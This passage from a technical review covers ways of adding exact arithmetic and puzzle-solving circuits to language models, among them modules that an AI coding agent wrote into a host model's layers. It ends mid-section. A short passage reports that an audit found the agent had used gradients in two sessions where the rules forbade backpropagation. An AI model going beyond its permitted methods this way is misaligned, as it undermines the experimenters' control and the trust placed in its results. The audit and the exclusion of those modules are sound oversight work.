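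Dugan and colleagues tested OccamLLM on nine kinds of calculation. Problems in the four basic operations used random positive or negative seven-digit numbers. The 8B and 70B versions of OccamLLM made no mistakes on 9,000 problems. Unmodified Llama 3 8B averaged 14.0% accuracy, with 44.9% on addition and 0% on multiplication. GPT-4o averaged 39.5%, but with a code interpreter it missed only 3 of 1,800 problems. The scorer accepted an answer if any number in the output matched the correct one, so formatting is unlikely to explain Llama 3 8B's low scores.

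IGC's benchmark, BIG-bench Arithmetic, uses numbers of up to five digits. Dietz and Klakow also fine-tuned the same host on the same data with an ordinary adapter, a small trained network that had as many weights as IGC (17 million) but no calculator:

| Operation | Adapter without calculator | IGC |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
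| Division | 75% | 98% |

The adapter serves as a format control, which the training curves show was necessary. Every version started at zero because the host made trivial formatting mistakes, then improved quickly once it had learned the template. The version without a calculator then stopped improving. Learning the format therefore explains the first rise, and the calculator accounts for most of the multiplication score. On addition, the calculator added only four points over plain training.

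Another experiment added a trained path that let information bypass IGC's calculator on its way to the output. The combined system varied more between training runs and performed worse overall. Dietz and Klakow suspect that the bypass learned faster than the calculator's connections but generalized badly.

Saldyt and Kambhampati report that Llama 3.2 1B learned to use the calculator perfectly, within nine epochs (passes through the training data) for numbers below 128 and four for numbers below 256. They don't report a score for Llama fine-tuned on the same problems without the calculator. Reading the numbers is easy because the Llama 3 tokenizer has a single token for each one, so the host has to learn only 128 or 256 codes. They also trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on sentences like "Add 3 and 4", and it reached 100% after 132 epochs. Training on answers alone can therefore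 teach a network to operate the calculator, but the task barely requires a pretrained language model.

### Reading errors and calculation errors

Mohsenvand proves that a system that answers a problem by calling exact procedures can be wrong only if a procedure computes the wrong function, a procedure receives the wrong input, or the system combines the results incorrectly. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these failures. If the calculator is exact, the remaining errors must come from its inputs or from how its result is used.

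IGC's calculator uses exact integer arithmetic on numbers of up to ten digits, so its 1% to 2% of errors must arise when the module reads the problem or when the host writes the answer. The lower score on division supports this. Dietz and Klakow attribute that score to the benchmark, which generates its operands differently from their training data. This difference doesn't affect exact integer division, but it can make the trained part of the module misread the problem. The paper doesn't report how many errors are reading errors, though comparing the problem with the digits and operator that IGC explicitly extracts would show this.

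A second version of OccamLLM can perform up to three operations at once, as in 2 × 7 + 3/2. It scored 99.9% with one operation, 98.2% with two and 96.1% with three, while Llama 3 8B fell from 78.1% to 40.2%. Each function is as reliable in a chain of three as it is alone, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly, so the extra errors probably come from choosing the wrong combination.

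Saldyt and Kambhampati got much worse results on sorting than on arithmetic. They compiled insertion sort, which puts the letters of a string in order one at a time, into the library and kept it frozen. The fine-tuned 1B host then correctly sorted 36.5% of eight-letter strings, 35.0% of ten-letter strings and 33.4% of twelve-letter strings. They attribute the low accuracy to the reading step, because one token can contain several letters and the training signal covers only the final answer. But they also report that the program often takes hundreds of steps and that small numerical errors grow over those steps.

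Neither explanation fits the scores well in its simplest form. If the host misread each letter independently, 36.5% on eight letters would imply about 88% accuracy per letter, and only 22% of twelve-letter strings would be sorted correctly. Numerical errors should also cause more failures on longer strings, since insertion sort takes roughly twice as many steps for twelve letters as for eight. Perhaps the host fails on whole strings that its tokenizer splits awkwardly. Supplying the correct letters directly would show whether the program or the host's reading is at fault, and Saldyt and Kambhampati plan a test of this kind.

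One experiment involved no language. Small networks received numbers as one-hot codes and only had to pass them to a compiled Fibonacci program and return the result. In the version for numbers below 128, accuracy was 85.8% at a recursion depth of 1, 46.4% at depth 4 and 100% at depth 6. The failures more likely came from connections that training had not learned properly than from calculations too long to train through, which should have caused the most trouble at depth 6. The version for numbers below 256, which had more training data, reached 89.4% at depth 4.

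The final answer can also be correct when the calculator reads the wrong operands. Saldyt and Kambhampati train the whole host and reward only the final answer. For "Add 3 and 4", the host could work out 7 itself, send 7 + 0 to the calculator and get the same reward. This is a realistic possibility because Llama can already add small numbers. The paper reports the answers but not the operands that reached the table. IGC is less prone to this problem because its training requires 3, 4 and a plus sign. Changing a value inside the calculator would be another way to check for the error.

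### Why word problems leave less to gain

A simple probability model can estimate the gain from an exact calculator. Let c be the probability that the host chooses the right operations and numbers, and a the probability that it then calculates correctly. If the two are independent, the host alone scores c · a, and an exact calculator raises this to c. On seven-digit multiplication, c is close to 1 and a is close to 0, so the gain is almost 100 points. On word problems with small numbers, c might be 0.8 and a 0.98, so the calculator raises the score from 78.4% to 80%. If the switch also triggers at the wrong moment in 5% of problems and ruins those answers, the score drops to 76%, which is lower than the host's score without the module.

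On most word-problem benchmarks with easy arithmetic, the 8B version of OccamLLM was about as accurate as unmodified Llama 3 8B, but it was noticeably worse on two, GSM8K and Single Eq. Dugan and colleagues attribute the losses to the switch. Llama often wrote expressions that the single-operation calculator cannot handle, such as 3 + 5 + 7 or ones with fractions or percentages. They had trained the switch to leave these to Llama, but it sometimes called the calculator anyway. A code interpreter did not improve GPT-4o's average on these benchmarks either, which also suggests that calculation was seldom the obstacle.

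One test used problems from the MultiArith dataset, rewritten with decimals and larger numbers to make the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning much. OccamLLM 8B did better on it than Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o with code. In one problem, Mike has 29 video games, 8 don't work, and he sells the rest for $73.57 each. Llama set up the calculation correctly but gave 21 × 73.57 as 1,549.17, while OccamLLM returned the correct 1,544.97. The comparison is good evidence that the module corrects calculation errors, although it favors OccamLLM somewhat because some of OccamLLM's training problems were adapted from MultiArith's training set.

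The example also shows that OccamLLM may need little information from the activations. By the time the calculator ran, the host had already written "21 (working games) × 73.57 (price per game) =", so the decoder only had to recognize the multiplication sign. Choosing subtraction after "she now has" is a harder test of reading the host's internal state, because the text does not state the operation. The benchmark scores combine both cases, so they do not measure how often OccamLLM succeeds in the harder one.

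Dietz and Klakow leave word problems out of scope. IGC runs once per message, before the host has written anything, so it could not carry out both steps in Mike's problem. Its digit slots also have no place for a decimal point. Dietz and Klakow suggest the host could create its own training data by adding calculations to existing text and keeping those whose results make the text easier to predict. They also expect a calculator to work better if developers include it from the start of training, because the host could then learn to represent numbers and operations in a form the calculator can read.

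Saldyt and Kambhampati claim that perfect arithmetic on numbers below 256 is "sufficient for datasets like GSM-8k", but they did not test this. An earlier version of their paper was more cautious, noting that a calculator helps only with intermediate calculations and that the model must still break the problem into steps. Mohsenvand's results support that caution. Sketchpad performs exact arithmetic at any length, working on a rendered sheet rather than from hidden activations. However, the version that holds conversations and calls the sheet when it needs a calculation scored 5.8 points below its unmodified host on new grade-school word problems.

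## Modules written into existing layers by an AI agent

OccamLLM and IGC connect a host model to a calculator through trained weights. Rivadeneira Quintero's *Don't Train It, Write It* avoids that training by having an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write both the calculation and its connections to the host as new weights inside the host's existing layers. The agent built adders, multipliers and solvers for six BIG-Bench Hard subtasks in small models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the test problems and the rules for judging success before the agent started, which makes the results easier to trust than those of most earlier grafts.

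### New heads and neurons in old layers

The agent places new attention heads and MLP neurons beside those a layer already has. The layer then computes

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l) + g · (a′(l) + m′(l))

where a′(l) and m′(l) are the contributions of the new heads and neurons, and g is the gate. Qwenputer and LM² added 11 and 40 layers to their hosts, but these modules add none.

The adder with 330 neurons and 90 heads does nothing while the host reads the prompt. At the token that opens the assistant's reply, one head checks whether the word "Reply" appears at the expected distance before it, and the gate opens if it does. Other heads then measure how many digits the numbers have, because matching digits are further apart in longer numbers. Qwen encodes positions by rotating vectors through an angle that depends on the position, so the module can make a head attend a chosen distance back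 by rotating its query by the right amount. The module converts the length of the numbers into such a rotation, and heads in the next layer fetch the two digits for the column the host is about to write.

Two more layers compute which columns create or pass on a carry. The last layer adds the two digits and the carry, subtracts 10 if the sum is 10 or more, and raises the logit of the resulting digit. For the first digit of 478 + 325, it receives 4, 3 and a carry of 1, and raises the logit of "8".

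A correct addition algorithm works on numbers of any length, apart from this design's limit on long runs of carries. Tests on longer numbers therefore mainly check whether the agent understood how the host encodes positions.

The agent built ten adders in separate sessions, five for Qwen2.5-1.5B and five for Qwen2.5-0.5B. They range from 248 to 6,358 neurons and from 55 to 189 heads, so the agent did not build the same network each time.

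### Fifty passes and a manual

In each session, the agent may run up to 50 passes through the host, each of which can process up to 512 prompts or read the activations for up to 1,024 texts. The agent used 5 to 24 passes for each adder and 7 to 34 for each of the other modules. The median session took 2.2 hours for adders and 4.5 hours for the other modules.

The agent practices on one set of problems. It can request the accuracy on a second set, the validation set, for each length or subtask, but it never sees those problems. It gets no information about the test set.

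The agent also receives a written manual based on earlier development sessions. The manual supplies the algorithm for multiplication and two kinds of puzzle. For the other two kinds of puzzle, the agent has to design the circuit without a supplied algorithm.

The rules forbid backpropagation and fitting weights to the answers of example problems, but they allow some other kinds of optimization. A separate AI agent audited 55 sessions and found that the module-writing agent used only direct formulas in 27, put numbers from a numerical search into the final weights in 21, and tried such a search but discarded the result in 7. In two of the 21, the module-writing agent used gradients and practice problems, without their answers, to make one of the host model's attention heads attend to the right part of the prompt. Rivadeneira Quintero kept these two modules out of the combined models and dropped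 an earlier claim that the method worked "without gradients or training data".

### Sealing the test

Before the first session, Rivadeneira Quintero stored the test problems, the decision rules and the sentences that would report each outcome. Digital fingerprints of these files went into the Bitcoin blockchain, so anyone who later receives the files can check that they have not changed. An evaluation program, also fixed in advance, then tested each puzzle-solving and multiplication module once on the sealed problems.

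For object tracking, the rules required at least three of five sessions to reach 90% on every subtask that the host could not do. A combined model had to achieve at least 70% of the gain that perfect modules would bring.

The preprint lists about 30 amendments to the procedure, most of them about hardware, scheduling or wording. It also reports that test scores became visible by accident three times. After the first accident, Rivadeneira Quintero wrote the rule for choosing modules for the combined models, and this rule selected the tracking module whose score had been visible. The effect was probably small, since four tracking modules had tied with perfect validation scores and no measured side effects, and the rule selected the one that had needed the fewest passes.

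A more serious limitation is that the code, test sets and session transcripts will become public only after a peer-reviewed venue publishes the work. Until then, outsiders can't check the fingerprints or repeat the experiments.

### Addition beyond the practiced lengths

The agent could run the host on sums of numbers with up to 12 digits, and the test went up to 30 digits. All ten adders got every test problem right. For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero trained a LoRA on the same practice data. In the 1.5B model, its accuracy was 91.5% on numbers of 1 to 12 digits, 13.0% on 13 to 20 digits and 0.0% on 21 to 30 digits. These scores come from the validation set, which favors the LoRA.

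Two other methods did no better with the same budget. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the host's residual stream, reached 64.7% on the practiced lengths, compared with 63.5% for the host alone. An evolutionary search, which varies numbers at random and keeps the best, solved 0.2% of the longest sums.

The adders would not yet help with ordinary arithmetic questions, because they respond only to questions asked in one way. To estimate what a more flexible adder could achieve, Rivadeneira Quintero gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a perfect external calculator for sums and differences. The model's score on 400 large-number word problems from GSM8K-Hard rose from 23.5% to 28.25%. This 4.75-point gain fell short of the 5-point minimum that Rivadeneira Quintero had set before the experiment.

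### Deciding what the host cannot do

The second stage used multiplication and the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles. In object tracking, several people exchange objects, and the model must say who ends up with what. "Web of lies" is a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers. In "Navigate", the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and in "Boolean expressions" it must evaluate formulas such as "not True or False".

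Before writing modules for these tasks, Rivadeneira Quintero had to know whether the host lacked a skill or had it but failed to show it. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) had found in *WeightBench* that AI agents are bad at making this distinction. They gave agents a mix of difficult but possible edits and requests that required knowledge the model never had. Three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50 on average, about the level of guessing, although each attempted only five such tasks.

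Rivadeneira Quintero therefore used a fixed criterion instead of the agent's judgment. A skill counts as absent only if the host stays within 5 points of chance both when it answers directly and under three chain-of-thought prompts, one of which explains the algorithm. By this criterion, Qwen2.5-1.5B could not track three, five or seven objects. For three objects, the best prompt gave 38.0% on 250 problems, just under the limit of 38.3%, so one more correct answer would have changed the classification. The scores for five and seven objects were nearer to chance.

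The host model could already solve the other three kinds of puzzle to some extent, especially with written reasoning. The new modules solve them without written reasoning.

### Results on the puzzles and multiplication

Of 50 sessions in the second stage, 45 produced a module. The other five reached a 12-hour limit after using only 10 to 19 of their 50 passes. These are the percentages for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the module scores averaged over the sessions that finished:

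| Task | Host, best chain of thought | Written modules | LoRA | Modules, new wording | LoRA, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 3 objects | 38.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 48.4 |
| Tracking 5 objects | 16.8 | 99.4 | 86.4 | 93.7 | 35.0 |
| Tracking 7 objects | 18.4 | 99.2 | 80.9 | 92.7 | 28.5 |
| Web of lies | 83.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 55.8 |
| Navigate | 80.8 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
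| Boolean expressions | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Long multiplication | 0.3 | 100.0 | 1.3 | not tested | not tested |

The multiplication row covers the 12 lengths at which Rivadeneira Quintero classed the skill as absent. The agent could run the host only on numbers of up to 6 digits, but all five modules for Qwen and all five for Gemma multiplied 20-digit numbers correctly in the test. In one session, the module at first solved only 52% to 94% of the validation problems between 14 and 20 digits, and the agent then revised it. So the agent did receive some information about the longer problems, but only as overall scores.

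The puzzles require modules of very different sizes. In a simple web-of-lies puzzle, Ann tells the truth, Ben says Ann lies, and Carl says Ben lies. Each "lies" reverses the answer, so with two of them, Carl tells the truth. A module can count the occurrences of "lies" at all positions at once, and the web-of-lies modules for Qwen occupy only one or two layers.

Object tracking depends on the order of events. For example, Ann holds a red ball, Ben a blue one and Carl a green one. If Ann swaps with Ben and then Ben swaps with Carl, Carl ends up with the red ball. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, Ben ends up with it. The tracking modules for Qwen use 18 to 23 of its 28 layers.

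On the puzzles' original wording, the LoRA nearly matched the modules on four of the six, so high scores there don't require an agent. The modules' clearest advantage is in long multiplication, but a LoRA is a weak baseline for that task. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that standard training stayed below 1% accuracy even on products of four-digit numbers, while a method that gradually removes written steps during training reached 100%. This doesn't show that better training would work for 20 digits, but the LoRA's 1.3% is what one would expect from ordinary training and doesn't measure how well the best trained model would do. The LoRA also had to infer the method from examples, while the agent could read it in the manual.

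### The combined models and their side effects

Rivadeneira Quintero combined five modules in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which raised its BIG-Bench Hard score from 19.95 to 41.05. Four modules raised Gemma 3 1B's score from 10.25 to 32.86. The multiplication module was left out of Gemma because it and the tracking module interfered with each other.

The modules run in a 32-bit version of the host, whereas the original uses bfloat16. To separate the effect of precision from that of the modules, Rivadeneira Quintero made a format control, which has the host's original weights in 32-bit form and no module. It scored 19.75, so the higher precision did not cause the gain. The scorer compares the probabilities of the listed options, so an unfinished or badly presented answer can't lower the host's score.

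The combined models matched this control wherever their tasks did not appear. Their next-token probabilities were identical at all 1,023,000 positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. They also gave identical answers to 15,845 questions from five other tests, and the same number of correct answers on each BIG-Bench Hard subtask without a module. The LoRAs, by contrast, changed the models' predictions on Wikipedia text, with a mean Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.13 in Qwen and 1.18 in Gemma.

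The combined Qwen model's most likely token differed from the original bfloat16 model's at 237 of every 10,000 positions. The format control differed at the same rate, so the difference comes from number precision and not from the modules.

Four of the 45 individual modules had side effects that exceeded the limits set in advance. One changed the most likely token at 44 of every 10,000 positions, and another lowered the host's score on a test of instruction-following by 2.2 points. Rivadeneira Quintero used none of the four in the combined models. During development, one module's gate opened at every line break and broke the tracking module beside it. After that, a module could go into a combined model only if it changed none of the other modules' practice answers.

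The identical results on Wikipedia text show that the gates stay closed on unrelated text, but they are weaker evidence about text that resembles a task. The multiplication template reads "What is a × b? Reply with only the final number." If a user asked for only the final digit, the gate might open and the module might start writing the whole product. Rivadeneira Quintero acknowledges in the preprint that close variants of a prompt can trigger a module, but does not measure how often this happens.

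The combined Qwen model also scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B, which is more than four times its size and reached at most 35.01. But almost perfect scores on six of the 24 subtasks raise the combined model's average. On the other 18, it averages only about 21, the same as the small model without modules.

### What happens when the wording changes

The gates in the puzzle modules respond as much to the fixed system message and solved examples that come before every question in a subtask as to the puzzle itself. A user who typed the same puzzle into an ordinary chat, without that text, would probably get the host model's usual answer.

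An early tracking module shows that this approach can be fragile. It solved all its practice variants, but these changed only names, objects and single words. When Rivadeneira Quintero also changed the sentence structure, the module scored 31% on three objects, below the unmodified host's 36.7%. It scored 30% on five objects and 25% on seven.

Rivadeneira Quintero then reclassified the first round of tracking sessions as development and started again with a new manual. It described the kinds of changes the agent should expect in sentence structure, without showing any of the test problems. In the second round, 29 of the 35 puzzle sessions that reached the test still scored 100% on the rewritten problems. The lowest score was 76.8%, on tracking seven objects.

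The combined Gemma model's accuracy fell to 78.3% on rewritten navigation puzzles. It solved all the puzzles in which the walker always faces forward, but only 57.7% of those with turns, where guessing would give about 50%. Part of the algorithm evidently did not get the right information from the new sentences.

The LoRA's performance dropped much more on most tasks, which supports the claim that the modules compute something more general than a memorized pattern. However, the comparison is biased toward the modules, because the agent knew what kind of rewriting to expect, while the LoRA was trained on problems in the original style.

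### A new capability or an algorithm on a template

Rivadeneira Quintero concludes that "some capabilities need not be trained; they can be written", but limits this to specific capabilities and makes no claim about general reasoning or understanding free language. A narrower description is that an agent attached known algorithms to prompts with a recognizable form.

The strongest evidence for the broader reading comes from long multiplication and tracking five or seven objects. The host model failed at these tasks even when allowed to reason before answering, although the token limit cut off many of its multiplications. After grafting, the new heads and neurons produce the answers without outside code. On the fixed template, this comes closer to a capability gain than anything in Neural Comprehension, where a script could have supplied the same characters.

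The agent's own work also contributed to the results, beyond the algorithms and manual it was given. It had to discover how each host model represents digits, words and positions, which no textbook algorithm specifies. In the two tasks without a supplied algorithm, 17 of 20 sessions produced a module, compared with 28 of 30 in the three tasks with one. Development sessions held before the manual was finished needed about as many passes to find a working module as sessions with the final version.

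The algorithms are standard, and a few lines of Python could carry out any of them. The host's gains also depend on the template. It can multiply two 20-digit numbers when the prompt has exactly the right form, but each task ends once the module writes the answer, so none of the experiments shows that the host can use the product in a longer piece of reasoning. The original plan included comparisons with an exact outside solver and with a simple parser made for the puzzle template, but Rivadeneira Quintero did not run them in the final test.

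The narrower description therefore fits the evidence better. The result is still substantial, because earlier compilers mostly produced separate networks or new layers, whereas this agent fitted working procedures into a model that someone else had trained for another purpose.

### Frontier models as compilers

Two other studies tested whether leading language models can write weights for small standalone networks, and examined what the models do when they write them. Neither study involves a graft. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) spent three days repeating experiments by researchers at MIT. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays Breakout, in a single reply and without tools. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, while the MIT team reported 517. Networks that Astra wrote for mirrored and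 upside-down versions of the game did equally well, so it was not recalling a published solution.

The networks were translations of simple programs. The one from the MIT experiment had only 815 nonzero weights. Two AI models independently turned a Breakout network by Astra back into Python code, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

Goworek and colleagues then tested handwritten digit recognition, a task for which nobody can write a short program. Astra's networks classified 49.6% of the images correctly. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0%, and training the same network gives 96.7%. The study is small, with mostly one to five runs per test, and the AI models under study wrote most of its code. Still, the contrast between the two tasks is large, and it matches the kinds of problem for which Rivadeneira Quintero's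 agent wrote modules.

In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 20 unpublished games. Language models received each game's source code and wrote either a network or a Python program to play new levels. When the models could design their own networks, those written by the four best models won 68% to 90% of the time, while the same models' Python programs won 97% to 100%. Lehmann describes these networks as "programs in network form". In them, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two.

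Written networks can also be sensitive to how a computer rounds numbers. In a version of the experiment with a fixed network design, a slightly less precise number format changed the decisions of 11 of 60 networks. Rivadeneira Quintero saw something similar with the multiplication modules, which had worked perfectly on the intended graphics cards. On a laptop with different hardware and software, three of the five modules for Qwen failed to change the model's original answer to an example problem.

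Lehmann tested a supposed advantage of writing a procedure as weights, that training could improve it later. The first update of reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights to earn more reward, removed most of the networks' success, and random changes of the same size did similar damage. If written modules inside language models are equally fragile, fine-tuning the whole model could destroy them, but neither Lehmann nor Rivadeneira Quintero tested this.

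## What new problems and longer numbers can prove

All ten of Rivadeneira Quintero's adders got a perfect score on the random sums in the sealed test, even though a long enough run of 9s can make each one fail. What a perfect score proves therefore depends on how the test problems differ from the practice problems and how many test problems involve the steps most likely to go wrong.

### What each kind of test rules out

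Suppose a builder develops an adder on sums of up to 12 digits, all worded "What is a + b?" New problems can differ from these in several ways:

| What is new | Example | What a high score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The digits | A 12-digit sum outside the practice set | The model only recalls practice answers |
| The length | A 30-digit sum | The model uses a table or pattern that fits only the practiced lengths |
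| The wording | "What do 478 and 325 come to?" | The gate opens, or the module finds the numbers, only in the original template |
| The task around the sum | "Is 478 + 325 more than 802?" | The model can print the result but not use it |

A model that reliably solves new sums must be doing more than recalling answers. There are 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers, and in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained each of their small models on at most four million examples, too few to cover them all. A model that solves new sums may still rely on patterns that work only for numbers of familiar lengths.

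In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026), a small model trained on every two-digit sum failed on three-digit ones, partly because it had learned to treat the hundreds position as a carry signal. It learned this because the answer to a two-digit sum has a 1 there if the tens carry and nothing otherwise. The paper also cautions that a failure doesn't necessarily mean the model hasn't learned to add digits. A model that has learned every rule for adding digits can still fail when the same small numbers appear in a different layout, because it takes digits from the wrong places.

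An ordinary calculator program connected to the host model could pass every test in the table, so none of the tests rules out a relay. They also can't show that the ability is new, because the host model may already have had it.

### The host's score at every length

The unmodified host therefore needs a score at each length. Rivadeneira Quintero tested it on 50 validation sums per length and counted addition as absent at any length where it got at most one right. By that standard, Qwen2.5-1.5B lacked addition at every length from 17 digits up, and Qwen2.5-0.5B at every length from 9 digits up. The larger host already solved 63.5% of the 1-to-12-digit sums before grafting, so much of its perfect score on short sums afterward is not a new capability.

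One correct answer in 50 is also compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence. These scores are for immediate answers. In a small pilot with chain of thought, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 3 of 20 sums at 15 digits and none at 20 digits, but 19 of the 20 attempts at 20 digits gave no final answer within 1,536 tokens, so the pilot is weak evidence of what the host can do.

### What a perfect score says about the error rate

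If a module gets each problem wrong with probability p, it solves n independent problems without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the error rate after a perfect score. The bound is 0.1% for the 3,000 sums in the addition test, but 3% for the 100 sums at any one length. For a perfect score on 20 problems, it is 14%.

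The bound applies only to problems drawn in the same way as the test problems. Both numbers in each of Rivadeneira Quintero's addition problems had the same number of digits, so the 3,000 correct answers provide no bound for sums like 4,871 + 96. They also provide no bound for rare types of sums within the test's range, such as those with long carries.

### Sums that random tests miss

A carry can travel far only through columns that sum to 9. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits do, so a random column has a probability of 0.1. A run of at least k such columns can start at the units, or just above a column with a different sum. In an n-digit sum, the expected number of these runs is

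E = 0.1ᵏ · (1 + 0.9 · (n − k)), for n ≥ k

Adding this up for 100 problems at each length from 1 to 30 gives the following figures, which ignore the small effect of leading digits never being 0:

| Length of run | Expected number in the 3,000 problems | Random problems needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.32 | 28,000 |
| 6 or more | 0.03 | 305,000 |
| 7 or more | 0.003 | 3.3 million |
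| 8 or more | 0.0003 | 36 million |

Depending on the adder, runs of five to eight columns can cause a failure. Even for an adder that fails at five, the whole test has about a 73% chance of containing no run that long. Such a run may also be harmless, since only about half receive a carry from below. A perfect score is therefore the most likely result for all ten adders, whether or not they are flawed.

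Testing an adder on much longer random numbers proves surprisingly little, because long carries are rare in them. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a network with 99 parameters to add 16-bit binary numbers. Each position repeatedly updates itself from its neighbors until nothing changes. Wei reports no errors at any tested length up to a million bits, with separate results for random sums and for the worst case, a row of ones plus 1. At a million bits, the worst case took 1,000,001 steps, while random sums took 22 because their carries stop much sooner. In decimal, a column passes a carry along only if its digits add to 9, which is rarer than the binary equivalent. The longest run of such columns in a random million-digit sum is typically about six, so an adder that fails only when a carry must cross eight would nearly always get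 the carries right.

### Building a test for long carries

The missing problems are easy to construct. Quirke and colleagues pick one of the two numbers at random and change some of its digits so that those columns sum to 9. In 555,555,555 + 444,444,448, the units column produces a carry that passes through the other eight columns, and the answer is 1,000,000,003. Changing the final 8 to a 3 removes the carry and makes the answer 999,999,998. A test needs both versions, because a module that defaults to no carry whenever the column that decides it is outside its range still gets the second one right.

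For 30-digit numbers, there are 435 ways to place a single run of 9s above a column that may create a carry. Testing each placement with and without the carry takes 870 problems, fewer than a third of the 3,000 in the random test. The test should also include numbers of different lengths and runs interrupted by a column that sums to 8.

A model can have high overall accuracy and still fail on a particular kind of sum. Quirke and colleagues describe an earlier one-layer model that reached 99% accuracy but answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001, because it could not pass a carry through more than one column. They trained new models with two or three layers on data that included many such sums. Of the resulting 46 models for addition, subtraction or both, 29 made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions.

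Sums that look difficult don't always test whether a module can pass a carry through several columns. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tests models on sums where every column carries, such as 999 + 999. The digits in each column add up to 18, so each column produces a carry on its own, and a module that uses only the previous column to determine each carry would still get the right answer.

### Models trained to handle longer numbers

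Success on numbers longer than those in training does not show that someone wrote the procedure into the weights, because training can also produce this ability. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), transformers trained on sums of up to five digits, and the widest model reached 17 digits by a lenient standard of 75% accuracy. Much depended on how the models represented position. If each position in the text has its own unrelated code, a model must learn the rules of addition separately for each position.

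McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, introduced Abacus embeddings, which give the same position code to digits in the same place in their numbers, so the model no longer has to count tokens to match them. According to *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024), a 16-layer model trained this way on numbers of up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, used a similar idea and a stricter criterion, median accuracy above 95%. Their one-layer models generalized almost perfectly, but only when numbers were padded with zeros and answers were written backwards.

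Later work has found other ways to help models handle longer problems. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on addition failed beyond the training length, but did better when also trained on longer examples of related tasks, such as adding without carries. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies tasks other than arithmetic. Its model repeatedly answers problems twice as long as those it last trained on, then trains on its own answers. Neither method shows length generalization in the strict sense, because training included longer inputs.

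The same caution applies to one of Rivadeneira Quintero's adders. It scored 14% accuracy at 20 digits and 0% at 24 on a validation request, and the agent then revised the module. In the other nine sessions, every validation request had already returned 100%.

Wei's factor of 62,500 is by far the largest among the 2026 results, but that network can only add binary numbers. *Rational Transductors* (2026) adds to a transformer a small learned state that is updated digit by digit. The combined model learned the exact carry rule, while a standard transformer trained on 20-digit sums scored 0% at 100 digits. The experiment switched off position codes, so a standard transformer could do better. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) covers a more typical range, training on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and testing on sums of up to 60.

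Given these results, the LoRA's 0% on 21 to 30 digits is a poor measure of what training can do, as Rivadeneira Quintero acknowledges. But most of the successful models learned addition from scratch, with position codes or number formats chosen for that task. Pretrained hosts mostly use rotary position codes, which McLeish and colleagues found weak for longer numbers, although adding Abacus embeddings helped.

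### Sketchpad's finite check

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad removes the problem of length by showing the model only one column at a time. Its host is Qwen3.5-0.8B, which accepts images as well as text. An outside program keeps the calculation on a sheet of squares and shows the model three squares as a picture. For addition, they contain the incoming carry and the two digits of a column. For 478 + 325, the model receives:

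| Carry | Upper digit | Lower digit | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| blank | blank | blank | stop |

The program writes each digit on the sheet, places the carry and moves to the next column. The carry is either blank or 1, and each digit is blank or 0 to 9, so addition has 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible pictures. Multiplication has 1,553 more, and subtraction and division another 651, for a total of 2,446. Mohsenvand trained a LoRA on all of them and then checked it on each one. A separate set of test pictures is unnecessary because no others can occur.

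If the model is right on every picture, each step leaves the sheet correct, and the next picture is again one that Mohsenvand has checked. A long run of 9s only repeats pictures such as 5 + 4 with a carry. Mohsenvand proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the model then gives exact answers for numbers of any length. The proof assumes that the outside program presents only the checked pictures and that the pencil-and-paper methods are correct.

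Random sums of two equally long numbers would not have covered all 242 pictures, because 40 of them occur only when one number has run out of digits. Nine such sums, of 4 to 1,024 digits, reached all of the other 202.

Division needs an extra step to keep the number of pictures small. In 4,100 ÷ 59, the model first finds how often 59 goes into 410. It uses only the digits 4, 1 and 5, so its estimate is 41 ÷ 5, or 8. Subtracting 8 × 59 = 472 from 410 gives a negative number, so the model lowers the estimate to 7 and then to 6, which is correct. The program scales the numbers beforehand so that the divisor's first digit is at least 5, which guarantees that an estimate is at most two too high.

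Rounding could still change an output, so Mohsenvand ran the full check, which took 3.5 minutes, on the laptop that runs the model. The correct token's logit led every other by at least 3.02, so a disturbance that moves each logit by less than half that lead, 1.51, cannot change the answer. Processing several pictures together moved logits by at most 1.09 in the combinations tested. In an earlier version, however, compressing the weights to four bits turned some leads of 9.4 into deficits of 8.9, so the guarantee does not carry over to other hardware or number formats without a new check.

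Sketchpad also solved all 220 problems in the comparison with ten other models. These are some of the scores, out of 20 at each length:

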